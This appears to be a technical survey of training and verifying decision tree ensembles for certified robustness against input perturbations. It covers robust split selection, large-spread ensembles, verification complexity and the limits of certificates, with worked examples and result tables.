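An operator who can retrain a model may prefer to keep a single boosted ensemble and change how its trees choose their splits. To enlarge the certified radius, robust training places thresholds where an attacker is less able to exploit them, but verifying the result may still take a slow exact search. Verifiable training restricts the ensemble so that exact verification is fast, but the radius may be small.

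### Splits chosen for the worst case

Ordinary training ignores how close the data points lie to a split's threshold. Chen and colleagues illustrate the risk with ten points in a plane. The best horizontal split classifies eight of them correctly, but the points lie so close to the line that an attacker can reduce the split's accuracy to zero. A vertical split classifies seven correctly, with or without the attack.

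The training rule scores each candidate split under the worst attack on the training rows. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, rows within ε of the threshold can end up on either side of the split, and all other rows stay on their original side. The algorithm picks the feature and threshold with the best worst-case score.

Finding the exact worst case is slow, because even twenty movable rows allow about a million arrangements, and the program would have to search them for every candidate threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore approximate the worst case. In a single classification tree, an attacker does the most damage by giving both sides of the split the same mix of classes, so the program looks for the arrangement that comes closest to this. For boosted trees, it tries only four arrangements: leave the movable rows where they are, send them all left, send them all right, or swap the two sides. This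 adds little time, but some other arrangement may be worse. The training score is therefore no guarantee of the finished model's robustness, and a verifier has to measure the radius afterwards.

Vos and Verwer (2021) introduced GROOT, a similar rule that avoids the search. It works for single trees and for random forests, whose trees train independently and then vote. The attacker's best arrangement depends only on how many rows of each class must stay left, must stay right or can move, so GROOT calculates it from these counts with a formula. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports that each split is the best available at its node, for a constant amount of extra work.

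Chen and colleagues used an exact solver to measure the average ℓ∞ distance to the nearest attack. Worst-case splits raised this distance from 0.034 to 0.054 on the RNA data, from 0.047 to 0.114 on the diabetes table, and from 0.064 to 0.315 on handwritten 2s and 6s. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0% on the RNA data but barely changed on the other two datasets.

Adversarial training, an older remedy, adds attacked copies of training rows to the data. Kantchelian and colleagues did this in every round of boosting. Chen and colleagues note that it made the digit model more robust to ℓ0 changes but less robust to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. Their explanation is that an attack found in a late round affects only the trees built afterward, so the fragile early trees stay in the ensemble.

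### Boosting against a certified bound

Andriushchenko and Hein train directly against the sum of worst leaves, the same fast bound that later certifies the model. Let y be +1 for a positive row and −1 for a negative one, and let G be the sum, over the existing trees, of the lowest value of y times the tree's score within the budget. If boosting adds a tree f, then

worst-case loss ≤ exp(−(G + min y·f(x′)))

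where the minimum is over all altered inputs x′ within the budget. Each new tree reduces the total of the right-hand side over the training rows.

If the input from the running example, x1 = 4 and x2 = 2, is a positive training row and the ℓ∞ budget is 1.5, its ordinary score of 4 gives a loss of exp(−4), about 0.02, so ordinary boosting would give it little weight. But its worst leaves add up to −2, which gives a loss of exp(2), about 7.4, so robust boosting gives it a large weight. Adding a stump that scores +3 for x2 ≤ 6 and −3 otherwise would raise the worst-case sum to 1 and certify the row, because the budget keeps x2 below 6. A stump with the same scores that split x1 at 4.5 would instead lower the sum to −5, because the attacker could move x1 to either side of the split.

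For each candidate threshold, the program finds the best pair of leaf scores by minimising a convex function, so any minimum it finds is the global one. It then prunes any splits that worsen the bound on the training loss, computed over the whole tree, so every tree it adds lowers that bound. In the worst case, its running time grows with the square of the number of rows, while XGBoost's grows slightly more than proportionally.

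Most pixels in the digit images are either 0 or 1. With a budget of 0.3, nearly all the robust model's thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so an attacker can't move these pixels across them. Ordinary and adversarially trained models often split close to 0 or 1.

The table gives robust errors from 2019 for trees of depth 4. Robust error is 100% minus exact certified accuracy.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Robust error, adversarial training | Robust error, worst-case splits | Robust error, robust boosting | Ordinary error, ordinary trees | Ordinary error, robust boosting |
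|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 27.0% | 13.1% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 46.8% | 40.3% | 35.7% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| RNA sequences, 0.025 | 24.8% | 24.2% | 21.3% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s, 0.3 | 15.1% | 6.9% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 14.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| Speed-limit signs, 0.031 | 26.7% | 28.8% | 20.9% | 14.2% | 13.8% |

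Robust boosting had the lowest robust error on all eight two-class tasks that Andriushchenko and Hein tried, usually with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Its robust error was higher than that of the best certified convolutional network of the time when classifying all ten handwritten digits (12.5% against 8.0%), but lower when classifying ten kinds of clothing (23.2% against 30.7%).

### Training time and verification time

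*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, from July 2025, compares eight training methods on six datasets under ℓ∞ perturbations. Every method was tuned for accuracy with and without an attack, and the results were verified with a mixed-integer solver. The table gives median results for six of the methods on the two security datasets, each cut to 10,000 rows. The perturbation budgets are 0.00015 for payment fraud and 0.007 for malware.

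| Method | Fraud: accuracy | Fraud: under attack | Fraud: training time | Malware: accuracy | Malware: under attack | Malware: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s | 58% | 41% | 0.6 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s | 56% | 45% | 1.9 s |
| GROOT forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s | 59% | 58% | 3.2 s |
| Forest with worst-case splits | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s | 60% | 57% | 4.1 s |
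| Boosted trees with worst-case splits | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s | 59% | 46% | 14 s |
| Robustly boosted stumps | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s | 60% | 60% | 442 s |

On these figures, GROOT offers most of the robustness of robust boosting in a thousandth of the training time on the fraud data. But the fraud results may depend heavily on tuning. Each attack budget was chosen to flip about a tenth of a tuned random forest's correct predictions, yet the forest in the table loses nearly nine-tenths of them. The study also suggests that some boosted models may have gained robustness by mostly predicting the more common class, but it doesn't report the separate accuracy for fraudulent payments that would show whether they did. On the Adult census data, an ordinary forest was about as robust as the specially trained models, with 84% accuracy under attack.

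Ordinary forests, GROOT forests and forests with worst-case splits took roughly ten times as long to verify as ordinary boosted trees. The two robust kinds of forest took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, while verifying the robust stumps took about a tenth as long as training them. The tuned models also differed in size, so the study does not show how much of the variation in verification time is due to the training method. The solver was unnecessary for the stumps, because grouping them by feature gives the exact ℓ∞ answer almost immediately.

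None of these split rules works against a feature-level attack, where the attacker can set a feature to any value and so send every training row to either side of any threshold on it. Every candidate split then has the same worst-case score, which gives no basis for choosing between them. This is consistent with the collapse that Wang and colleagues measured in stumps trained for ℓ∞ robustness when a single feature could take any value. Protection against such changes depends on how the trees share features.

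### Keeping thresholds apart

The 2025 study states that nobody had designed a training method for low verification time. But Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, had already done so. Their large-spread ensembles meet one condition. Whenever two different trees test the same feature, their thresholds v and v′ on it satisfy

|v − v′| > 2k

where k is the attacker's budget. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

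The factor of 2 arises because the attacker can move a feature by at most k in either direction. The feature's possible values therefore span 2k, and two thresholds further apart than this cannot both fall within that range.

In the running example, trees A and B test x1 at 5 and 3. These thresholds are 2 apart, so the ensemble meets the condition only for ℓ∞ budgets below 1. At a budget of 0.9, an attacker can push x1 across at most one of the two thresholds, whatever its original value. At 1.5, an attacker can push x1 = 4 across either threshold but not both, so the sum of worst leaves is too pessimistic.

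The condition lets an analyst study each tree separately. Suppose the cheapest attacks on two trees both changed the same feature. Each would have to push it across a threshold, and both thresholds would lie within k of the original value, hence within 2k of each other. The condition rules this out. Attacks on different trees therefore change different features and can be combined without interfering, and any attack on the whole ensemble can be divided into one part per tree. The cost of a combined attack follows from the costs of its parts:

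- Under ℓ0, it is their sum.
- Under ℓ∞, it is the largest of them.
- Under ℓ2, it is the square root of the sum of their squares.

### From separate attacks to a knapsack

The 2023 ensembles predict by majority vote, so every tree counts equally and the attacker should flip the trees that need the smallest changes. Suppose five trees vote correctly, and flipping them takes ℓ2 changes of 1, 2, 2, 5 and 6. The attacker needs to flip three trees, and the smallest combined change that does so is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The row is safe if the attacker is limited to a total change below 3. For N nodes and m trees, this check takes O(N + m log m) time under any of these norms, where the m log m term is for sorting the changes by size.

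In a boosted ensemble, a large feature change aimed at one tree may alter the total score more than small changes aimed at several. Calzavara and colleagues treat this case in their 2025 paper. In their example tree, the negative row (9.1, 0.1) scores 0.2. Moving x1 past 10 takes a change of about 0.9 and raises the score by 0.1, while moving x2 past 5 takes about 4.9 and raises it by 0.6. The better choice depends on what the attacker could do to the other trees with the rest of the budget. The attacker therefore faces a knapsack problem in which each leaf has a weight (the change needed to reach it) and a value (the gain in score), and the attacker can choose only one leaf per tree.

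Under ℓ∞, a combined perturbation is only as large as the largest one needed for any single tree, so the attacker can choose the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree at once. Adding those leaves' values therefore gives the ensemble's exact worst-case output, and verification takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

### What the condition means for ℓ0

The formal definition measures the gap between two thresholds with the same norm as the attack. The ℓ0 norm counts the coordinates that differ, and a threshold is a single number, so the gap is 1 if the thresholds differ and 0 if they are equal. Even a budget of one feature requires a gap above 2, so an ensemble is large-spread under ℓ0 only if no two trees share a feature. Such an ensemble is large-spread for every ℓ0 budget.

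Calzavara and colleagues do not state this explicitly, but their treatment of ℓ0 is consistent with it. In one proof, they build an ensemble for ℓ0 in which each tree has its own features. In their experiments, the ℓ0 models have the same accuracy on each dataset for budgets of one, two and three features, as expected if the condition does not depend on the budget. The 2023 paper also mentions that training the trees on different features trivially satisfies the condition.

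FPA separates features in the same way, but it assigns them at random and counts votes. A large-spread boosted ensemble lets each tree choose from the features still available, so columns that work well together can end up in one tree. But it lacks FPA's protection against altered training data. Each boosted tree learns from the errors of the earlier ones, so an altered training column can affect trees that don't use it.

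The running example fails the ℓ0 condition because A and B share x1. Merging them into one tree with two splits on x1 leaves every prediction unchanged and satisfies the condition. Any stump ensemble can be rearranged this way into one tree per feature, so stumps are easy to verify exactly under ℓ0.

#### Filling in the table

To solve the knapsack problem, the 2025 algorithm fills in a table. Let M(i, q) be the largest loss of score that an attacker can cause in the first i trees with a budget of q, starting from M(0, q) = 0. For each tree, the attacker either leaves it alone or moves the row to a leaf with cost c ≤ q and gain g:

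M(i, q) = max[ M(i − 1, q), max over leaves of M(i − 1, q − c) + g ]

In the running example, the merged tree can lose 3 points and tree C can lose 2, each for one changed feature:

| | Budget 0 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged tree A + B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both trees | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Lowest total score | 4 | 1 | −1 |

The last row confirms the ℓ0 radius of 1. A single run gives the answer for every budget up to the largest in the table.

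#### Which budgets stay hard

Calzavara and colleagues prove that verifying a large-spread boosted ensemble is still NP-hard for ℓ1 and ℓ2. They claim the same for ℓ0, but that part of the proof fails because it represents a whole number s by a tree with s features. The number one million, which takes only seven digits to write, would need a tree with a million features, so the reduction does not run in polynomial time. Their algorithm shows that the ℓ0 problem can be solved in polynomial time, since its running time is at most proportional to the number of leaves times the budget, and the budget never needs to exceed the number of features.

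| Budget | Majority vote | Boosted scores |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | polynomial | linear |
| ℓ0 | polynomial | polynomial |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 | polynomial | NP-hard, with a pseudo-polynomial algorithm |

"Pseudo-polynomial" means the running time grows with the size of the numbers, not just with how many digits they have. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the sizes of feature changes are rarely whole numbers, so the program multiplies them by a power of ten (after squaring them for ℓ2). A value of 0.123 becomes 123, and each extra decimal place makes the table ten times wider. An analyst can save time by keeping fewer places, and the bound stays sound if they round these values down and the budget up.

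### Building an ensemble that meets the condition

The 2023 method starts from an ordinary random forest with two to six times as many trees as it needs. It adds trees one at a time, preferring those with the fewest conflicting features, and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts until the condition holds. Choosing trees without moving thresholds did not work, because any two trees in the original forests conflicted. For large ensembles, splitting the features into up to six groups and training a smaller ensemble on each can help.

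Moving thresholds after training can make the model less accurate. With 101 trees of depth 6, accuracy on a malware dataset fell from 98% to 88–89%. On Webspam, a collection of web pages, it fell from 94% to 85% at the largest budget. But the restriction often enlarged the radius as a side effect. On images of T-shirts and dresses at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, certified accuracy rose from about 51% to 89%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 92%.

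The 2025 method builds the condition into LightGBM. Once a tree has used a threshold on a feature, later trees cannot use another threshold too close to it on that feature. Each later tree picks the best split still allowed and can correct errors left by earlier trees. On Webspam, the boosted ensemble had 97% accuracy at the budget where the voting ensemble had 85%. With tuned models, large-spread boosting matched ordinary LightGBM to the nearest percentage point on all three datasets under ℓ∞.

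The ℓ0 version blocks a feature completely once a tree has used it, and it cost 0 to 3 points of accuracy:

| Data | Features | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Certified, 1 change | Certified, 2 changes | Certified, 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and dresses | 784 | 97% | 96% | 96% | 90% | 85% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 784 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Webspam | 254 | 99% | 96% | 91% | 86% | 79% |

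For comparison, the ordinary clothing model had a certified accuracy of 86% after three changes. The ordinary digit model's certified accuracy is known only to be between 23% and 65%, because the exact solver often reached its limit of ten seconds per image. On Webspam, the solver timed out on more than 90% of rows.

These results are strong for feature-level attacks, but all three datasets have hundreds of features. A dataset with 30 features allows at most 30 trees, and far fewer if each tree uses several features.

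#### Exclusive use of the exposed columns

The restriction can be much lighter if an attacker controls only some of the features. Each of those features can then appear in just one tree, but all the trees can share the rest. Calzavara and colleagues apply this to two Twitter spam datasets. The first describes accounts with 15 features, 8 of them easy for a spammer to change, and the second describes links with 25 features, 4 of them easy to change. When no two trees shared an easily changed feature, accuracy was 94% for accounts and 99% for links, within about one point of the ordinary models.

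They then checked how far a spammer could lower the score by changing one feature that is cheap to change. For every link tested, the drop was small enough that a link rated at least 98% likely to be spam could not fall below 50%. This is weaker than certifying each prediction, since a link rated 90% might still evade detection. Checking all 63,401 links took eight seconds.

### How much faster verification becomes

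In the 2023 experiments, verifying a large-spread forest on the whole digit test set took 129 seconds. Silva, the exact verifier from Ranzato and Zanella, took 112 times as long (14,448 seconds) on an ordinary forest of the same size and left 190 images unresolved.

Calzavara and colleagues describe a speed-up of up to 100 times for boosted ensembles, but individual results vary far more than that. The table gives the time to verify 500 rows on ordinary and large-spread models with equal numbers of trees and nodes. The exact solver is Silva for ℓ∞ and a mixed-integer program for the other budgets.

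| Data | Budget | Ordinary ensemble, exact solver | Large-spread ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 1 s | 13 s |
| T-shirts and dresses | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Webspam | ℓ∞, 0.0008 | 2,142 s | 4 s |
| Webspam | ℓ1, 0.004 | 424 s | 5 s |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | ℓ0, 1 to 3 features | 23 s | 1 s |
| Webspam | ℓ0, 1 to 3 features | 902 s | 2 s |

The first row shows that an NP-complete problem can be easy in a particular case. Part of the gain in the ℓ0 rows comes from model size. The solver averaged 0.05 seconds per digit image on an ordinary ensemble as small as the large-spread one, but often took more than ten seconds on the ordinary ensemble tuned for accuracy. An operator who wants faster ℓ0 verification could therefore try a smaller ordinary model first. On Webspam, verification would still take an average of 1.8 seconds per row with that approach,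 compared with about 4 milliseconds for the large-spread ensemble.

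## Checking that the certificate matches the attack

An ℓ0 radius usually counts changed columns, but an attacker changes a form answer or a sensor's readings, and one such change can alter several columns. An operator therefore has to restate the radius in terms of what the attacker can do before relying on it.

### Counting sources instead of columns

When a pipeline has split categorical features such as occupation into yes/no columns, changing one of those features alters two columns. A radius of 3 columns therefore covers a change to one such feature but not to two.

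A column count can also understate robustness. Suppose a model's score starts at −2 and rises by 3 for each occupation column that is 1. Every applicant has one occupation and so scores 1, which means no change of occupation can flip the class. But clearing the applicant's column without setting another would leave a score of −2, so the radius in columns is 0. The mixed-integer program avoids this error by requiring exactly one column per categorical feature to be 1.

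Suppose each sensor in a plant feeds four columns: its latest reading and the mean, minimum and maximum over the past hour. A radius of 4 columns covers any false readings from one sensor, but not from two. A radius of 3 does not fully cover one sensor. If sensors feed different numbers of columns, the radius must be at least the sum of the two largest column counts to cover every pair of sensors.

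Time series make the mismatch much larger. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, trained XGBoost and CatBoost on tables with a separate column for each sensor channel at each time step. Their air-quality data has nine channels and 24 time steps, or 216 columns, so an attacker who controls one channel can change 24 of them. In their heart-rate data, one channel fills 512 columns.

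Grouping columns by source makes the certified radius a count of sources. With FPA, the operator puts all of a sensor's columns in one group, so a compromised sensor can change only one vote. If the operator instead split the air-quality columns at random among nine submodels, one channel's columns would usually end up in eight or nine of them. However, grouping by source limits the number of groups to the number of sources. With nine channels, there can be at most nine submodels, and the radius can be at most 4.

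For stumps, the operator adds up the losses of each source's columns, then subtracts the largest totals from the score. In the running example, the losses are 3 for x1 and 2 for x2. If one sensor feeds both, its total loss is 5, which exceeds the score of 4, so the radius is 0 sensors even though it is 1 column. For deeper trees, an exact search can run once per source, letting all of that source's columns vary together. A mixed-integer program can do the same with a 0-or-1 variable for each source.

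Some columns combine two sources, such as the difference between two temperature readings. With FPA, the operator can put both sensors and the combined column in the same group. The certificate still counts sensors correctly, but there is one fewer group.

### Columns that move together or cannot move

A certificate that treats columns as independent can overstate or understate robustness when one column is calculated from another. The example input, x1 = 4 and x2 = 2, fits both the rule x2 = x1 − 2 and the rule x2 = 6 − x1. Under the first rule, raising x1 to 9 also raises x2 to 7, and the class flips. The attacker only had to change x1, but the ℓ0 radius of 1 doesn't cover this attack because both columns changed. Under the second rule, x2 can exceed 6 only if x1 is negative, so if x1 can't be negative, no possible attack flips the class.

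An SMT solver can take such a rule as an extra constraint, since it already handles arithmetic. Methods that work only with boxes cannot represent the rule exactly. They can still give a sound answer by letting both columns vary freely whenever the attacker changes x1, but may then fail to certify some safe rows.

Columns the attacker can't change are simpler to handle, because the search can hold them fixed. If x2 comes from a credit bureau and the attacker controls only x1, the lowest possible score is 1, so the row is safe whatever value the attacker gives x1. Similarly, smoothing can add noise only to the features an attacker controls, and joint budgets can set separate limits for categorical and numerical features. All of these certificates depend on the operator correctly identifying who can change which column.

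A certificate isn't valid if its search skips possible inputs, though the search can include impossible ones. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to find boxes that contain no training rows, with edges at the ensemble's own thresholds, and then keeps its search out of those boxes. This makes sense for the paper's purpose, which is to find realistic examples of unstable predictions. But a box without training rows may contain inputs that nobody has submitted yet, and a fraudster could submit one. For a certificate, the search should exclude only inputs that the live system will reject.

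### Discarding impossible noisy copies

Smoothing also creates impossible inputs, such as a noisy copy with a negative payment. An operator might discard these copies and take the vote among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) proves that putting the resulting vote share into the usual formula can produce a false certificate.

Their example has one feature and noise with σ = 1. The system keeps only the copies below −1, which vote for class 0, and those above 1, which vote for class 1. At an input of −0.1, 18.4% of all copies fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1. Class 0 therefore gets 57.6% of the votes kept, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the setup is symmetric around zero, so the vote flips at zero, only 0.1 away.

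The smoothing proof limits how quickly the probability of a fixed set of noisy copies can change as the input moves. A share of the kept copies is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the attack can change the denominator as well as the numerator. The remedy is to count the discarded copies in the denominator. Let s₁ be the share of all copies that the system keeps and assigns to the winning class, and s₂ the same for the runner-up. The valid radius is

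R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(s₁) − Φ⁻¹(s₂)]

In the example, this is ½ × (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, exactly the distance to the flip.

The usual formula remains valid if the set of possible inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two possible inputs contains only possible inputs. Minimum and maximum values for each column keep the set convex, as does a rule that a balance can't exceed a credit limit, but a rule that a fee is either zero or at least 10 does not. Repairing impossible copies instead of discarding them, as Li's clipping step does, also keeps the formula valid.

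Khilji and colleagues measured the error on an image classifier that discards copies unless it is over 90% confident about them. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.5, the invalid calculation counted 60.1% of images as both correctly classified and certified. The valid calculation gave 32.0%, and ordinary smoothing without discarding gave 39.2%. They also searched around 128 images and confirmed 12 class changes inside the supposedly safe radius. The experiments used neural networks, but the theorem holds for any classifier, including a tree ensemble.

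### Which model, and how strong a guarantee

Fast bounds and exact searches certify the ensemble an operator already has, while smoothing, FPA and large-spread training certify a replacement that the operator must then deploy.

The strength of the guarantee also varies. Exact search and FPA give certainty, while sampled smoothing gives a stated confidence for each input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes a proxy certificate that takes much less computation but has a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over inputs.

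The proxy is a quick test, such as whether the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a cutoff. The method sets the cutoff using a sample of ordinary, unattacked inputs and smoothing bounds on how much an attack could change the results. It then guarantees that

P(the attack changes the prediction and the proxy approves it) ≤ α

The probability is over future inputs, the calibration sample and the noise. The operator can use the proxy alone or run full smoothing on the inputs it rejects. On ImageNet, with α = 5% and an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the costs were:

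| Method | Images approved | Model runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 | for each image |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 | on average |
| Proxy, then smoothing if rejected | 72.4% | 829 | on average |

Fifty of the runs in each row choose the predicted class.

If an attacker altered each of 10,000 inputs, this guarantee would allow 500 changed predictions to be approved on average. Since the proxy alone approves only 56.1% of images, up to about one approval in 11 could be false.

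An average guarantee is particularly weak protection against fraud. In the card-payment data where 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, an attacker could flip the prediction for every fraudulent payment and the proxy could approve them all, yet the rate of false approvals would be only 0.17%, far below 5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold separately for individual inputs, classes or subgroups. The shortcut is also less useful for boosted trees, because summing the worst leaves is already fast and covers every attack in the budget.

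### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class but does not show whether the attacker has already altered the input. If an attack moves a row far enough into the wrong class, the altered row can have its own certificate.

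This can happen with FPA. Suppose 21 submodels vote 15 to 6 for the right class, and an attacker changes nine features, which switches nine of the 15 correct votes to the wrong class. The wrong class now leads 15 to 6, so the altered row has a certified radius of 4.

But that attack needs nine changes. Suppose the operator has good reason to believe that attackers can change at most four features, and accepts a prediction only if the received row has a radius of at least 4. The original row is within four changes of any accepted row, so it must have the same prediction. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard way to use a certificate. For example, an attacker who changes four features could turn a 13–8 vote into 9–12. The class flips, but the received row has a radius of only 1, so the operator rejects the prediction.

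Used this way, a certificate still can't detect an attack, but it shows that no attack within the budget changed the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee, so their objection applies to operators who treat any positive radius as a sign of safety or who have no sound basis for the budget.

An attacker may use a different kind of change from the one the certificate covers. On a table with 100 columns, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.1, because moving every column by 0.1 already uses an ℓ2 distance of 1. Operators can certify against the kinds of change they expect, but they can't do this for attacks nobody has thought of.

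Certificates may even help attackers, who can use a published radius to rule out changes that are too small to work. Cullen and colleagues recommend restricting access to the radii. Restricting access helps only while the model is private, because anyone with a copy of a tree ensemble can find the nearest attack directly with an exact search.

Finally, they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences, and that certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". They agree that partial protection is better than none, but expect complacency to outweigh the benefit. They support this with a comparison to privacy guarantees, not with data on how operators behave. The risk is plausible, but the remedy is to publish the budget with the certificate and keep the other controls, not to do without the proof.

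### Checking the model as a whole

A certificate for one applicant's row gives no information about the next applicant's. Some verifiers instead search the whole input space. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) call a model sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can get different classes. If no such pair exists, nobody can flip any prediction by changing only those features, even on rows the operator has never seen.

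The running example is sensitive to x1, because with x2 = 7 the score falls from 2 at x1 = 4 to −1 at x1 = 6. It is also sensitive to x2, because at x1 = 3 the score falls from 1 to −1 when x2 passes 6. Yet the usual input has an ℓ0 radius of 1, so changing either feature alone cannot flip its prediction. A model can fail the global test on every feature and still have valid certificates for many rows.

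Searching all inputs is also harder than checking one row. For stumps, computing the exact ℓ0 radius of one row takes little more than sorting the losses, but Varshney and colleagues prove that testing sensitivity to a single feature is NP-hard even for them. Their proof turns each number in a list of whole numbers into a stump, which adds that number to the score if its own feature is 1. A last stump, on the feature being tested, adds either −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5. Changing that feature can flip the class only if some of the numbers add up to exactly k, and deciding whether they do is NP-complete.

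In practice, the search is often feasible. For one feature at a time, Ahmad and colleagues' tool took an average of 8 seconds on an 80-tree model of RNA data. It took about 20 minutes on a 100-tree model of particle collisions, where some searches reached the one-hour limit. Varshney and colleagues later handled models with up to 800 trees of depth 8.

Any model that relies heavily on a feature is likely to be sensitive to it, so showing only that a model is sensitive is not very informative. Ahmad and colleagues therefore look for confident flips, where the predicted probability goes from well above one half to well below it. Naik and colleagues measure how much of the input space is affected. Their tool, XCount, divides the space into boxes at the model's thresholds and estimates how many boxes have a large change in score when a chosen feature crosses a few thresholds. In tests with a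 30-minute limit, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems, while the next best method solved 721. Its estimates were designed to be within 10% of the true count with 90% confidence.

They suggest that a regulator might require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. An estimate of 0.8% would pass, since the true figure would be at most 0.89% with that confidence. But the count gives every box equal weight, so 1% of the boxes could contain most of the applicants or none of them. It also includes changes in score that don't change the class. In the running example, crossing one threshold on x1 changes the score by 3 in all six boxes, but changes the class only in the bottom row.

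#### Predictions that flip and flip back

Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for a different fault, called a glitch, in which a small, steady increase in one feature flips the prediction and then flips it back. In their example, a university's model rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. The running example has a glitch at x2 = 7, where the score goes from −1 to 2 and back to −1 as x1 passes 3 and then 5.

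Glitches help separate suspicious flips from reasonable ones. If a university has a cutoff grade, applicants just above and below it should get different answers, so neither can have a large certified radius. Chandra and colleagues checked 2,200 rows on one published model and found 258 where a small change could flip the prediction. The training labels also differed near 35 of these rows, so those flips might be correct. The labels agreed near 137, and there were too few training rows near the other 86 to judge. The same search found only 34 glitches.

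Their tool found glitches in almost every published model they tried. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose again as a measure of cell deformity increased. Three oncologists independently confirmed this was an anomaly. This kind of search helps find faults before deployment, but a model without glitches can still be easy to attack. For example, a model that approves applicants above a single cutoff has no glitch, but an applicant just below the cutoff needs only a tiny change to pass.

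### Why surviving sensor failures is not a certificate

Boosted trees did well in Brandt and colleagues' benchmark of failing sensors without any special defence. The models predict quantities such as tyre temperature from other measurements. The benchmark corrupts one sensor channel at a time in ten ways, including drift, noise and a stuck reading, at 20 levels of severity. XGBoost had the best average rank for error across nine datasets, followed by CatBoost. Corruption raised XGBoost's error by 28% on average, compared with 72% for an ordinary transformer (a type of neural network) and 25% for a transformer trained on attacked data.

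These averages can hide severe failures. On the tyre-temperature data, corruption raised XGBoost's error by only 19% on average. Yet for at least one combination of channel and failure, the model was no better than always predicting the training average, even at the lowest severity. The lowest severity can still be a large change, because a stuck sensor at that level outputs a constant close to its average and so provides no information.

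A certificate would have to cover every sequence of readings that a compromised sensor could send. The benchmark tries ten patterns with limits on their size, and an attacker could choose readings that match none of them. To certify one of these models, an operator could let all of a channel's columns take any values, then add up the lowest reachable leaf values across the trees and, separately, the highest, to get a sound range for the prediction. The nine-channel air-quality model would need nine such calculations per row, and an exact search could narrow any range too wide to be useful.
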